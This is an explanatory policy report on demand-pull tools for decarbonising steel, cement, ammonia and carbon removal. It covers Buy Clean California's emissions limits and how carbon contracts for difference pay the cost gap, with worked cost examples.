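# Demand-Pull Tools for Sectors Without Cheap Clean Substitutes

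## What demand-pull tools are and the cost gap they pay for

Demand-pull tools are policies and pledges that reward sellers for selling or delivering a product, by guaranteeing them a buyer, a price or both. Governments and companies use them where a cleaner product exists, or could exist, but costs more than ordinary customers will pay. The main cases are steel, cement, basic chemicals such as ammonia, and carbon removal, which means taking carbon dioxide (CO2) out of the air and storing it. Health funders used the same approach to bring vaccines to market, and there are now proposals to use it for products that make AI systems safer.

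Clean production in these sectors has not had the fall in costs that brought solar power and batteries into wide use. According to the International Energy Agency's *Deployment of clean energy technologies, materials and fuels*, about 80% of the world's solar and wind generation now costs less than power from coal or gas, while there is still almost no market for near-zero-emission materials. Steelmakers have announced 105 million tonnes of near-zero capacity since 2020, about 5% of world production, but have taken a final investment decision on only 5% of the announced capacity. The largest obstacle is the cost gap, which is the extra cost of making a product cleanly instead of conventionally, measured per unit of product or per tonne of CO2 avoided.

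### Why the clean versions cost more

Steel accounts for about 7% of global CO2 emissions, mostly because blast furnaces use coal to strip the oxygen from iron ore. Melting scrap in an electric furnace avoids that step. But *Forging a Global Clean Steel Economy* (Rutkowski, Pitt and Larsen, 2026) points out that the world already recycles most of its steel, good scrap is scarce, and products such as cars need purer metal than scrap alone can usually supply. A clean steel industry therefore needs a different way of making iron.

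The leading candidate is direct reduction, in which a hot gas removes the oxygen from ore pellets without coal. With natural gas, the process cuts ironmaking emissions by about 40%. With hydrogen made from clean electricity, it can cut nearly all of them, but the hydrogen is expensive where clean power is expensive. The furnaces also generally need pellets with more than 67% iron, and the open market supplied only about 48 million tonnes of those in 2024, or 3% of the global ore trade. Even a competitive process spreads slowly, because blast furnaces last for decades. Rutkowski and colleagues note that direct reduction with natural gas already competes on cost but still makes only about a tenth of the world's steel. Direct reduction with hydrogen is much further from being competitive. The IEA calculated in 2026 that, without policy support, a steelmaker would have to be paid to take the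 hydrogen for its costs to match the conventional route.

Heating limestone to make cement's main ingredient releases CO2 from the stone itself, so a cleaner fuel cuts only part of the emissions. Most near-zero projects plan to capture the CO2 at the kiln. Blömer (2025) explains in *Challenges in designing an industrial decarbonization support scheme* that the expense lies in the capture equipment and in moving and storing the gas. The IEA's *The Breakthrough Agenda Report 2026* (2026) puts the premium for near-zero cement at 75–150%.

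Ammonia, the basis of nitrogen fertiliser, is made with hydrogen that producers now get from fossil fuels. The IEA estimates that capturing the CO2 from that process makes ammonia about 30% more expensive. Making the hydrogen with electricity instead can raise the cost of ammonia to as much as three times the conventional level, depending on local energy prices. Producers have little room to pass on these extra costs when their product affects the price of food.

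Carbon removal has no polluting version to compare its price with, because the customer receives only the removal and no product such as steel or fertiliser. The cost gap is therefore the full price. Whiting's *How 6 heavy-emitting industries are working to decarbonize* (World Economic Forum, 2024) lists high costs, immature measurement methods and weak support from policymakers as the obstacles. Under one pledge Whiting describes, companies each commit to contract for at least 50,000 tonnes or $25 million of removal by 2030. The two options are equal at $500 a tonne, which roughly indicates the price the pledge's designers had in mind, not a market price.

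### How large the gap is for steel

*Pure green steel costs almost double NW EU HRC price* (2025), by the commodity-price reporting company Argus, puts the operating cost of steel made with clean hydrogen in north-west Europe at €1,074 a tonne at the end of December 2024. That was €544 more than the cost of blast-furnace steel. Hot-rolled coil, a standard steel product, sold for about €558 a tonne at the time.

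Turning this into a cost per tonne of CO2 requires the emissions of both kinds of steel. The campaign group behind Transport & Environment's *Green steel can cut climate impact of car production* gives 1,800–2,250 kg of CO2 equivalent per tonne for conventional steel and 50–400 kg for green steel. The switch therefore avoids between 1.4 and 2.2 tonnes, and the gap per tonne of CO2 is

€544 ÷ 2.2 ≈ €250 at the low end, and €544 ÷ 1.4 ≈ €390 at the high end.

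In 2025, the carbon price in the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), the EU's cap on emissions from power and industry, was about €70 per tonne of CO2. Saving that amount on each tonne avoided would cover between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the gap. This rough calculation understates the gap because it leaves out the capital cost of a new plant and does not subtract any carbon cost already included in the blast-furnace figure.

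Other estimates vary so much that no single percentage deserves much weight. SteelOrbis' *Europe risks losing green steel leadership without stronger policy backing* cites a Stockholm Environment Institute estimate of a 20–30% premium for hydrogen steel. The consultancy Oxera's *Driving demand for low carbon commodities* (2025) puts the premium at 35–70%, and the IEA's *Breakthrough Agenda Report 2025* (2025) puts it at 50–140% for early plants running on pure hydrogen. The estimates differ partly because they count different things; the IEA's range, for instance, leaves out carbon prices and subsidies. They also differ because the premium varies between places. Rutkowski and colleagues modelled costs in 2030 and found a premium of 33% in Japan, 29% in Australia and 12% in India. A government that offers every plant the same payment will therefore overpay some and pay others too little to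 switch.

### Pull, push and restriction

Governments have two other ways to deal with the gap. Supply-push is support paid before any sale, such as a research grant or a subsidy for building a plant. Restriction is a rule that forbids, caps or charges for emissions. For example, the EU ETS limits total emissions and requires companies to hold tradable allowances, whose price is the market carbon price.

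Push and pull tools differ mainly in when the producer gets paid, and so in who loses money if a project fails. A government that pays for a furnace in advance bears the loss if the furnace never runs. Under a pull tool, the government pays for tonnes delivered, and the producer has to finance everything until delivery.

Steel shows the weakness of relying on push. In 2025, companies cancelled about 10% of announced investment in hydrogen-only ironmaking. Rutkowski and colleagues found that 87% of the cancelled capacity belonged to ArcelorMittal projects that had received significant state funding, and the company blamed conditions in the hydrogen market. That fits the costs of the process, which are mostly ore and hydrogen, with labour and capital making up much less. Even with a grant for the furnace, each tonne of iron is still too expensive. The weakness of pull is that a promise to pay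 on delivery is little help to a laboratory that cannot afford a pilot plant.

The line between demand pull and restriction is not always sharp. Transport & Environment wants the EU to make carmakers use a rising share of green steel. This rule would create demand, and the IEA's *Demand- and Supply-Side Measures for the Industry Transition*, a policy brief of May 2026, classes such rules as demand-side measures. But it would leave carmakers no choice, which puts it closer to restriction than to pull. A carbon limit in public contracts looks like a restriction, but a mill that misses the limit loses only one customer and may still sell to everybody else.

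### Why the market does not close the gap

The most basic market failure is that emitters do not pay for all the damage they cause. A high enough carbon price would correct this, but the IEA thinks that raising carbon prices enough to make near-zero-emission materials competitive may be impractical in the near term. The specific case for demand-pull tools rests on other market failures that a carbon price does not fix.

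Uncertainty about future carbon prices is one obstacle to investment. A company deciding whether to build a plant today needs some idea of the carbon price 15 or 20 years from now, and the EU ETS does not guarantee that price. The plant may look profitable on the average forecast and still fail to get a loan, because the lender cares about the low forecast. Blömer, who advised the German government on its support scheme, treats this uncertainty as separate from the problem of the price level. A carbon price of €70 is too low for many projects, but even a much higher price would not be enough if investors expected it to fall.

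The first company to run a hydrogen furnace at full scale also pays for mistakes that its rivals learn from for free, so each company has a reason to let another go first. Economists call this a spillover, and it justifies paying early plants more than the value of the CO2 they avoid, though not indefinitely. The IEA's *Demand and Supply Measures for the Steel and Cement Transition* (2025) suggests that a technology is usually mature enough to affect supply chains at around 1% of its market, after which wider adoption becomes easier. Blömer similarly argues that subsidies should be limited to innovative projects, because supporting a large share of a market is costly and likely to distort it.

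Buyers also tend to wait for one another to go first. A new steel or cement plant may produce a million tonnes a year and needs many customers over decades. A single carmaker that orders clean steel early pays the highest price and still may not fill the plant's order book. If it waits, it may get the same steel more cheaply once others have paid for the first plant. The producer struggles to borrow without offtake agreements, which are contracts to buy future output at an agreed price, normally paid on delivery. In 2025 the IEA found publicly disclosed agreements for just under 2 million tonnes of near-zero steel a year by 2030.

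Hydrogen shows the same pattern. The IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026) reports that only about one in five export projects has identified a possible buyer, and that 30% of those buyers have made a firm commitment. About 6% of projects therefore have a committed buyer.

Public buyers purchase so much steel and cement that they could create demand for lower-emission versions, but Oxera found that public infrastructure contracts often go to the lowest bid, with no credit for lower emissions.

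The World Economic Forum argues in *Beyond the Premium* (2026) that the core technologies for steel and aluminium work and that the bottleneck is finance, because long-term demand, stable policy and transparent prices are lacking. The IEA is more cautious and expects a large part of heavy industry's emission cuts to come from technologies not yet fully ready for widespread commercial use. Both can be right if the technologies have been proven only in a few plants. But the choice of tool depends on how much of the problem is technology rather than demand, because a guarantee to buy the product does not make an unreliable process work.

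### Steel in a car

The same cost gap can be ruinous for one company in a supply chain and barely noticeable to another. For example, a car might sell for €35,000 and contain 0.9 tonnes of steel. Those two numbers are illustrative, but the steel prices are from Argus.

The 0.9 tonnes of conventional steel in the car cost about €500, at €558 a tonne. Clean steel costs €544 a tonne more, which adds about €490 (0.9 × €544). This almost doubles the steel bill but raises the price of the car by only 1.4%, which agrees with published estimates. *The EU should lead the green steel race* (2024), by the climate think tank Sandbag and the research institute CEPS, cites a range of 0.5–2%, and the IEA expects less than 2%.

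Transport & Environment estimates a much smaller extra cost of €57 a car in 2030, with 40% green steel. If that car also contains 0.9 tonnes of steel, the implied premium is about €160 a tonne of green steel, less than a third of the gap that Argus reported. The group assumes that green steel will get cheaper while carbon pricing makes conventional steel more expensive, and it counts steel made from scrap as green. The €57 is better read as a forecast that depends on those assumptions than as the premium for clean steel today.

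The premium on cement also shrinks along the supply chain, from the IEA's estimate of 75–150% on the cement itself to 40–80% on concrete and less than 5% on a finished house, road or railway.

The buyer at the end of the supply chain is therefore best able to bear the cost, because the material makes up little of its product's value. But that buyer seldom buys directly from the mill. Most purchases go through parts makers and contractors, for whom steel or cement is a large expense, and the IEA observes that complex supply chains make it hard to pass the cost along. Sandbag thinks carmakers can pass it along much more easily than builders, so it wants cars to be the first market for green steel, though they use only about 12% of the world's steel.

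Even a premium of 1.4% can matter to a carmaker. If it earns, say, 5% on that €35,000 car, it makes €1,750. If competition stops it from raising the price, the extra €490 takes more than a quarter of its profit. Society can afford clean materials, as the small premiums on final products show, but a particular company may still not volunteer to buy them. The four main pull tools try to get around this problem.

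### Four tools and how to choose among them

Carbon limits in public contracts, often called Buy Clean rules, cap the greenhouse gas emissions from making each unit of a material the government buys. Suppliers use an environmental product declaration (EPD), a verified statement of the emissions from making a product, to show that they comply.

A carbon contract for difference (CCfD) is a long-term contract in which the state pays a plant the difference between an agreed strike price per tonne of CO2 avoided and the market carbon price. If the market price rises above the strike price, the plant pays the state.

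In a pooled company pledge, several firms each promise to buy a certain amount or share of clean product by a certain date. The best-known example is the First Movers Coalition, which the US government and the World Economic Forum launched in 2021. Its steel buyers promise that at least 10% of the steel they purchase will be near-zero-emission steel by 2030.

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy a set amount of a product that does not yet exist, or that nobody yet makes at scale, if it meets a published specification. The seller has to develop the product and normally receives the money only on delivery.

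| Tool | Who pays | What the buyer or state promises | Which risk it removes | How mature the technology must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon limit in public contracts | Public agencies, through any rise in contract prices | To buy only material below the limit; no fixed price or volume | Losing public work to a cheaper supplier whose emissions exceed the limit | On sale now from several suppliers, with verified emissions data |
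| Carbon contract for difference | Taxpayers, less any money the plant pays back | A fixed value for each tonne of CO2 avoided, typically for 10–15 years | A low or unstable carbon price | Ready for a full-scale plant, though not yet in wide use |
| Pooled company pledge | Member companies and, if they can pass the cost on, their customers | To buy a share or amount by a date; firm only once a member signs an offtake agreement | Part of the doubt about whether customers exist | Close enough to market to deliver by the date |
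| Advance market commitment | Governments, charities or companies that fund it | To buy a set amount if the product meets the specification | Developing a product and finding no buyer | Can be early, provided the buyer can specify and test the result |

The table is a starting point, because a tool's effect depends a good deal on its design. A strict carbon limit requires cleaner technology than a loose one. The IEA expects uniform limits to work at first mainly by removing the most polluting materials, so a public agency that wants near-zero cement would need to add a purchase quota or pay a premium. A CCfD makes clean production worth more but doesn't secure buyers for the steel unless the contract also covers sales.

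For that reason, a single project may need two of the tools. A cement kiln with carbon capture faces high costs for many years and sells much of its output to public works, so a CCfD could cover the cost while public contracts provided customers. A hydrogen steel plant that sells to carmakers could use company pledges instead of public contracts, provided the pledges became signed orders. Carbon removal has no final product over which to spread the cost. An advance market commitment suits it better than the other three tools because it creates a customer where there would otherwise be none.

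## Setting a carbon limit in public contracts, as Buy Clean California does

The Buy Clean California Act of 2017 was the first US state law to limit the emissions from making materials for public works. For each material it covers, the law requires an emissions cap, called a global warming potential (GWP) limit, measured in CO2 equivalent. A contractor who wants to use a steel beam in a state bridge must show that the mill's emissions are within the limit.

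The Act took almost five years to affect a contract. Under the original timetable for the bill, AB 262, limits were due in January 2019 and enforcement in July of that year (Fong, 2022, *Western Regional Carbon Conversion/Utilization Procurement Grant Workshop*). Amendments in 2018 (AB 1817) and 2021 (AB 137) delayed these dates, added exemptions and allowed separate limits for different products within a category. The state's Department of General Services published the limits on 1 January 2022, and they apply to contracts awarded from 1 July 2022. The last year of the delay came after climate groups objected that the limits were too lenient to make much difference (Cox and Milko, 2022, *Lessons Learned from California Buy Clean*), so industry resistance does not explain all of it.

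### Choosing materials and collecting declarations

The Act originally covered structural steel, concrete reinforcing steel (rebar), flat glass and mineral wool board insulation. Mineral wool makers complained that they had to meet a limit while makers of competing insulation did not. A 2024 amendment, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 1207* (2024), widened the category to all insulation. The department expects to publish the additional limits in January 2028.

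Everything else depends on the environmental product declaration (EPD). A manufacturer assesses the product's life cycle under the rules for its category, and an independent reviewer checks the result. For these materials the count stops at the factory gate and has three parts:

GWP = A1 (raw materials) + A2 (transport to the factory) + A3 (manufacturing).

California accepts only emissions figures for a single plant, because a company-wide average could hide one mill's high emissions. It also wants figures from the mill, not from the fabricator, the firm that cuts, bends and drills the steel afterwards. Fabrication adds 10% or less to the emissions of steel products, and Cox and Milko explain that officials thought the paperwork too expensive for the small firms that do much of this work.

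*Department Exemptions to Environmental Product Declarations in Public Contract Code § 3503* (2019), by the state transport department, Caltrans, estimates that an environmental product declaration (EPD) costs about $10,000 per material and takes 40 to 80 working days, provided the manufacturer has already done the life cycle assessment. That is trivial for a large mill, which can use the same EPD for about five years, but not for a supplier with one small order.

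### Turning an industry average into a limit

The law, as printed in Counsel Stack's *California § 3502*, requires the department to set each limit at the industry average of plant-level emissions. If the plants that have published EPDs are too few to represent the industry, the department may instead use an industrywide EPD, which a trade association normally produces.

In 2022 it did so for every material. Only one rebar manufacturer had plant-level EPDs, while the rebar association's figure covered about 75% of US production. Nobody had published plant-level EPDs for flat glass. Industrywide EPDs weight each plant by its output, but Cox and Milko point out that the associations do not disclose the weights. The state therefore cannot fully check the calculation behind a limit it takes from the industry it regulates.

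Some of these EPDs describe steel after fabrication, when part of the metal has become waste. The department removes that effect by dividing by one plus the waste rate. The rebar association reported 778 kg of CO2 equivalent per tonne of fabricated bar, with 3% waste:

778 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 755 kg per tonne of bar as it leaves the mill.

The limits below come from the California Department of General Services' main page for the programme, *Buy Clean California Act*. The last column counts the plants whose EPDs meet the current limit, using values from the department's *Buy Clean California Act global warming potential adjustment study* (2025).

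| Material | Limit from 2022 | Limit from 2025 | Plants that meet the 2025 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-rolled steel sections | 1,010 kg per tonne | 1,010 | 13 of 14 |
| Hollow steel sections | 1,710 kg per tonne | 1,710 | 15 of 23 |
| Steel plate | 1,490 kg per tonne | 1,490 | 7 of 14 |
| Rebar | 890 kg per tonne | 755 | 18 of 27 |
| Flat glass | 1,430 kg per tonne | 1,430 | 5 of 5 |
| Mineral wool board, light | 3.33 kg per m² | 2.68 | 4 of 6 |
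| Mineral wool board, heavy | 8.16 kg per m² | 6.82 | 0 of 1 |

All figures are in CO2 equivalent, and those for insulation are per square metre at a standard thermal resistance. According to the study's text, only four glass plants meet the limit, but all five values in the study's list are under it.

### Writing the limit into tenders

*California § 3503* (Counsel Stack, 2026) requires a state agency to include the limit in its bid specifications. The agency must also require the winning bidder to submit a plant-level environmental product declaration before installing the material. The original bill also let an agency set a stricter limit than the state's, according to LegiScan's *CA AB262*.

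An agency may waive the requirement if compliance is technically infeasible, would significantly raise costs or delay the work, or would leave only one possible supplier. Emergency work is also exempt. Caltrans turned these broad grounds into fixed thresholds, applying the rules only to contracts that are worth at least $1 million and last at least 175 working days. A $2 million job lasting 150 days is therefore exempt, as Caltrans' *FAQs for BCCA* confirms. Within a covered contract, a mill supplying less than 5,000 pounds of structural steel or 20,000 pounds of rebar needs no EPD.

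The exemptions exclude little steel. When Caltrans applied the time and weight thresholds to its contracts from 2016 to 2018, the rules still covered about 91% of its structural steel and 92% of its rebar. Other agencies have similar thresholds. The University of California's *Buy Clean California Act Program* exempts contracts below $1 million and materials costing less than $25,000. A contractor who installs a covered product on a university project without approval may have to pay to remove it.

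### Testing a steel beam

Suppose Caltrans awards a $20 million bridge contract lasting 300 working days, and the contractor plans to buy 100 tonnes of wide-flange beams from one mill. The contract is large and long enough for the rules to apply, and the beams weigh about 220,000 pounds, far above the weight threshold.

Under the California Department of General Services' *Buy Clean California Act Environmental Product Declaration Compliance Guide* (2023), the reviewer next confirms that the EPD covers a single plant, follows the right category rules, names an independent verifier and will still be valid when the beams are installed. The reviewer should reject an EPD that fails any of these checks, whatever the emissions. The reviewer then identifies the product type to determine which limit applies. Wide-flange beams count as hot-rolled sections, so they must meet the 1,010 kg limit, not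 the looser one for plate.

Nucor's Yamato mill in Arkansas has an EPD value of 816 kg per tonne. If raw materials accounted for 500 kg, transport for 40 and manufacturing for 276 (an invented split), the check would be

500 + 40 + 276 = 816 ≤ 1,010, so the beams pass.

Nucor's Berkeley mill in South Carolina has a value of 1,600, so its beams exceed the limit. For 100 tonnes of beams, the difference in emissions between the two mills is about 78 tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

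For fabricated beams, the reviewer compares only the EPD's raw-materials figure, which already includes the mill's emissions and the wasted steel, with a separate limit of 1,080. A fabricated beam at 1,050 therefore passes, though a reviewer who mistakenly used the other limit would reject it.

A product either passes or fails. One of Gerdau's mills has a value of 466 but gets no advantage over the Arkansas mill at 816. Cox and Milko suggest making emissions one of several factors in scoring bids, mainly to avoid rejecting products that narrowly miss the limit. Scoring would also give mills already under the limit a reason to cut emissions further.

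### What the 2025 review changed

The department must review the limits every three years, starting in January 2025, and may only lower them. By the first review, many more plants had published EPDs, and the department tried averaging them directly. The seven North American mills making hot-rolled sections averaged 820 kg, below the limit of 1,010, but the average for plate was 1,791, above the limit of 1,490.

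The department went back to industrywide EPDs for all materials after deciding that it should not pick whichever method gave the lower number for each one. The limits for hot-rolled sections, plate and glass stayed the same because the trade associations had issued no new figures. The new figure for hollow sections was slightly higher than the old one, so the law did not allow the state to adopt it. The limits fell by 15% for rebar, 20% for light insulation and 16% for heavy insulation.

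A trade association whose members have become cleaner therefore has an incentive to publish its new average just after a review, which could keep the old limit in place for three more years. Nothing in the study suggests that any association did so.

The new rebar limit excludes some producers. Of the 27 mills, 26 were below the old limit of 890, but only 18 meet the new one. Steel Dynamics (768 kg) and Vinton Steel (760 kg) have no listed mill that passes. In heavy insulation, the only plant with a suitable EPD reports 8.02 kg, above the new limit of 6.82, so an agency that needs the product would have to find a supplier with a new EPD or grant an exemption.

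### Why concrete is missing

Concrete would have been the most important material on the list. Canary Media's *Are concrete makers moving fast enough to switch to lower-carbon products?* (2021) reports that all references to concrete and cement were removed from the bill in May 2017, while interested parties were giving their views. Sierra Club's *Letter from Sacramento* (2017), by a supporter of the bill, names Cemex, CalPortland and Lehigh Hanson as opponents.

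CPCPA, a concrete-pipe trade group, argued in its *Letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee Chair asking to reject AB 262* (2017) that counting emissions only up to the factory gate is wrong for a product people buy for its long life. This objection is fair when an agency is choosing between concrete and plastic pipe, but much weaker when two suppliers offer concrete of the same strength and durability.

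A contributor to the online discussion *Buy Clean California* recalled that cement makers also called their product "trade-exposed", arguing that buyers could switch to lower-carbon imports and the local industry might collapse. That argument is hard to reconcile with a 2009 letter, quoted by the Sierra Club, in which California's cement makers told the state that their product generally had a smaller carbon footprint than cement from elsewhere. If that was still true in 2017, a limit would have helped their California plants. The Sierra Club attributes their opposition to the dirtier plants they also owned outside the state. This is plausible, but the Sierra Club was their opponent.

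California has since tried to cut cement emissions mostly by other means. Its cap-and-invest programme, a restriction, covers emissions from large cement plants in the state. A 2021 law, SB 596, directs the California Air Resources Board to plan how to cut emissions per tonne of cement to 40% below the baseline by 2035 and reach net-zero emissions by 2045. The plan was due in July 2023, but the board did not publish its *Draft SB 596 Cement Strategy* (2025) until March 2025. The Clean Air Task Force (2026), an environmental group, still sees substantial technological, economic, infrastructure and investment barriers to meeting the target.

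Since February 2025, Caltrans' *Environmental Product Declarations (EPD)* has required declarations for concrete and asphalt on large projects, but it sets no carbon limit. Caltrans may withhold $6,000 for each missing declaration. SB 778, a bill before the legislature in 2021, would have set limits for concrete by region and performance class, but concrete still has no limit under the Act. The Minnesota Department of Administration (2026) has set limits for ready-mix concrete in state buildings, starting with projects advertised from 15 July 2026, so concrete is evidently not too complicated for a GWP limit.

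### Has the Act reduced emissions or raised prices?

The state's published compliance material lacks the data to answer this. The department's website lists a "compliance report", updated on 23 April 2026, but it is the guide to checking EPDs used in the example above and has no figures for products accepted or rejected, tonnes bought or emissions avoided. The department has built a database of EPDs and actual purchases, so it should be possible to produce them.

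The falling industry averages are weak evidence that the Act worked. The rebar association published its lower figure in September 2022, less than three months after the limits took effect, and EPDs normally use a year of earlier data. Mills may have acted in anticipation of the law, but they may also have bought cleaner electricity for other reasons. The drop may also partly reflect a 2020 change in the calculation rules for steel EPDs. The new insulation figures date from December 2023, so producers had more time to respond to the law, but these figures don't separate the possible causes either.

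The paperwork itself adds little to prices. A $10,000 EPD that covers 500,000 tonnes of steel over its life adds two cents a tonne. Any serious price increase would have to come from weaker competition, and rebar is the place to look for it because a third of the listed mills now miss the limit. A study could test for this by comparing rebar bids on covered and exempt contracts before and after January 2025.

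### Limits near the average and EPDs that do not match

The limit, set at the industry average, excludes half the plate mills but only one of the 14 mills making hot-rolled sections. This is partly because the limit for sections comes from an industrywide figure well above what most individual mills report. Even if the limit had been the plant average of 820 kg, 11 of the 14 would still have met it.

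The limits are also far too loose to require new technology. The beam mills that meet them are already operating, and no producer needs to build a hydrogen furnace to sell beams to California.

EPDs are also less precise than a pass-or-fail limit requires. A mill running below capacity reports higher emissions per tonne because it still has to power the plant. Analysts choose different databases and assumptions, and a revision of the category rules can change a result by several percent with no change at the mill. Maruichi-Leavitt misses the limit for hollow sections by 3 kg in 1,710, or 0.2%, and Vinton misses the rebar limit by 0.7%. Differences that small may result more from the analyst's choices than from how the steel was made.

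Averages have the same problem. Four of the 12 North American entries for plate come from one company, JSW, with values between 2,100 and 3,490 kg. Without them, the average falls from 1,791 to about 1,290. Cox and Milko also report that the average used to set one of the limits included inaccurate data from one EPD programme operator. Officials caught the mistake, which would otherwise have left the wrong limit in place for three years.

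For steel, the GWP figure also leaves out how much scrap the mill used. *Beyond the GWP Number*, by ResponsibleSteel, which runs a private steel standard, recommends publishing the scrap share beside the emissions. A mill can lower its GWP by melting more scrap, but good scrap is scarce, so another mill may have to use more iron ore.

### Sending the clean steel to California

The most serious weakness is that suppliers can comply by changing which customers get which steel, which economists call reshuffling. Nucor's two mills show how this could work, though nothing suggests the company has done it.

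Suppose each mill sells 10,000 tonnes of beams a year, half to public projects covered by the limit and half to private builders. Before the limit takes effect, public and private projects each account for 12,080 tonnes of CO2 equivalent (5,000 × 0.816 + 5,000 × 1.6). Once it takes effect, the company supplies all public projects from Arkansas and all private ones from South Carolina. Public emissions fall by 32% to 8,160 tonnes, but private emissions rise to 16,000 tonnes. The state could report the 32% reduction even though neither mill has changed anything and total emissions remain 24,160 tonnes.

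Whether a limit can force a change in production depends mainly on the share of the market that must meet it (*p*) and the share of output that already does (*c*). If *p* is smaller than *c*, suppliers can satisfy every public buyer by redirecting existing output. If *p* is larger, there isn't enough compliant material, so someone has to clean up a plant or build a new one.

Public projects account for about 32% of the emissions from making US construction materials, according to a presentation from the Environmental Law Institute (2023). Even if every public buyer in the country adopted California's limits, *p* would be around 32%. Already, 93% of plants making hot-rolled sections meet the limits, as do 67% of those making rebar and 50% of those making plate. These are shares of plants, not tonnes, and freight costs or a shortage of particular shapes would make some swaps impractical. Still,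 the shares exceed *p* by enough that reshuffling looks like the easiest response for most of the steel the Act covers. If all public buyers used a limit that only the cleanest 20% of output could meet, reshuffling would not be enough.

### The case for disclosure first

Defenders of lenient limits reply that a state needs data to set a good limit, and that manufacturers will not produce the data until a customer demands it. The Minnesota Buy Clean Task Force makes this argument for requiring EPDs, which it considers vital to significant emission cuts later. A lenient start also keeps enough bidders in the market while agencies learn to check the documents. Cox and Milko describe this work as, in effect, turning contracting officers into auditors of a paper trail through the whole supply chain.

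When California set its first limit for rebar, one manufacturer had plant-level environmental product declarations (EPDs). By the 2025 review, seven manufacturers had published them for 27 mills. Demand from public buyers very probably caused much of the increase, but not all of that demand came from California, since other states and the federal government were asking for EPDs in the same years.

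Cox and Milko expected the state to begin the promised next stage in January 2025 by using only plant-level EPDs, but the department kept the trade associations' averages. It had enough disclosed data to lower the limit for hot-rolled sections by almost a fifth, but chose to keep its method consistent.

### The federal and European versions

The US federal government tried a more demanding design. An executive order of December 2021 created a Buy Clean Task Force, and in 2022 Congress funded low-carbon materials for federal buildings and roads. According to a submission by the Steel Tube Institute (2024) and other steel groups, the highway programme had to identify the best 20% and best 40% of products, as well as the average. Buyers were to look for materials in the best 20% first and use the looser thresholds if those were unavailable. Six of the seven North American beam mills in California's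 review meet the state's limit, but one or two would meet a best-20% standard.

The programme did not last long enough to test whether stricter thresholds change production. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and that July Congress rescinded the money agencies had not yet committed. California's limits survived because they are set under state law.

The EU has long let public buyers consider environmental performance but has mostly not required it. A revised regulation on construction products, in force since January 2025, lets the European Commission set mandatory minimum environmental requirements for public purchases of those products. In its Clean Industrial Deal of February 2025, the Commission announced plans to add sustainability and European-preference criteria to public purchasing in strategic sectors. Binding EU-wide rules would cover a far larger market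 than California's, which raises *p*. They would force producers to change only if the Commission set the thresholds strictly enough to keep *c* below *p*.

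## How a carbon contract for difference pays the cost gap

A carbon limit can keep the dirtiest mills out of public contracts, but it doesn't fund cleaner ones. A carbon contract for difference (CCfD) provides that funding by topping up the market carbon price to an agreed strike price. Xiao and Meeus, in *Carbon contract for difference*, find that four EU countries now use these contracts (Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands) and that their designs differ substantially.

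### How the idea became a contract with a single plant

Carbon contracts were first proposed more to address companies' distrust of governments than the cost of clean steel. Helm, Hepburn and Mash explained in *Credible carbon policy* (2003) that companies invest too little when they expect a government to go back on its carbon tax or emissions cap after they have built a plant, because they cannot undo the investment. In 2005 Helm and Hepburn proposed long-term contracts as a remedy, and their chapter *Carbon contracts* followed in 2007. A government could still loosen its cap by changing the law, but if the carbon price then fell, it would owe the company money under the contract, so the company is protected if the government weakens its policy after the company has invested.

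A general contract of this kind does not specify how the company must cut its emissions. If the guaranteed price is far above the market price, the company could collect it for small efficiency gains across its old plants, none of which leads to near-zero production. According to Lösch, Eckstein and colleagues in *Carbon Contracts for Difference as essential instrument to decarbonize basic materials industries*, this is why Richstein's *Project-Based Carbon Contracts* (2017) ties each contract to one project. This removes the carbon price risk for that project and so makes it cheaper to finance. It also suits the state, because public money is at risk only in the chosen projects and companies cannot trade the contracts, as Clean Air Task Force's *Why are carbon contracts for difference gaining popularity in Europe* (2022) notes.

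Germany added protection against energy prices. IREES's *Concept Study Project-based Climate Protection Contracts for Greenhouse Gas-Neutral Industrial Production* traces the scheme to a pilot programme in the National Hydrogen Strategy. According to Blömer, the plan for a small pilot grew into a national scheme after the 2021 election, and the government signed the first contracts in 2024.

Bruegel (2021), a Brussels think tank, proposed similar contracts for technologies that work in demonstration plants but cannot find finance. Under a CCfD, the company still bears the risk that its equipment fails or it produces less than planned. The contract doesn't provide a hydrogen pipeline either. Bellona's *CO2-Differenzverträge als Basis für Investitionssicherheit* (2026) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which industry, fuel suppliers and pipeline builders need one another to be ready at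 the same time, which no single company can arrange.

### The formula and a worked example

In its simplest form, the yearly payment is

payment = (benchmark emissions − project emissions) × (strike price − EU ETS price).

- *Benchmark emissions* are what an efficient conventional plant would release in making the same amount of product. Germany takes them from the EU ETS product benchmarks, which also determine how many free allowances a plant receives.
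- *Project emissions* are what the new plant actually released that year.
- The *strike price* is the price per tonne of CO2 avoided in the company's winning bid.
- The *EU ETS price* is the market price of an allowance to emit one tonne.

Take an invented hydrogen plant that emits 10,000 tonnes of CO2 a year, where the benchmark is 110,000. It avoids 100,000 tonnes. Producing cleanly costs the company an extra €5 million a year in capital and €10 million in running costs, before any carbon costs. Lösch and colleagues derive the strike price by dividing the extra cost by the tonnes avoided:

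€15 million ÷ 100,000 = €150 per tonne.

At a carbon price of €70, the state pays the plant €80 per tonne, or €8 million a year. If the carbon price rises to €170, it exceeds the strike price by €20 and the plant pays the state €2 million a year.

| Case | Strike price | Carbon price | Payment to the plant | Value of the avoided CO2 in the carbon market | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | €150 | €70 | €8 million | €7 million | €15 million |
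| Dearer carbon | €150 | €170 | −€2 million | €17 million | €15 million |
| Cheaper hydrogen | €130 | €70 | €6 million | €7 million | €13 million |

The total covers the plant's extra costs and stays the same whatever the carbon price. *Carbon Contracts for Difference*, a 2021 paper by the German energy exchange EEX, gives the example of a carbon capture project in the Netherlands. Its strike price was €80 a tonne when the market price was around €60, so it would have received €20 a tonne.

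*Carbon contracts for difference design* (Hoogsteyn, Bruninx and Delarue, 2025) explains why a steel plant with almost no emissions still needs protection from the carbon price. Conventional producers add their carbon costs to the price of steel, and the clean plant sells at the same price without having those costs. When the carbon price falls, the steel price falls too, and the clean plant loses income.

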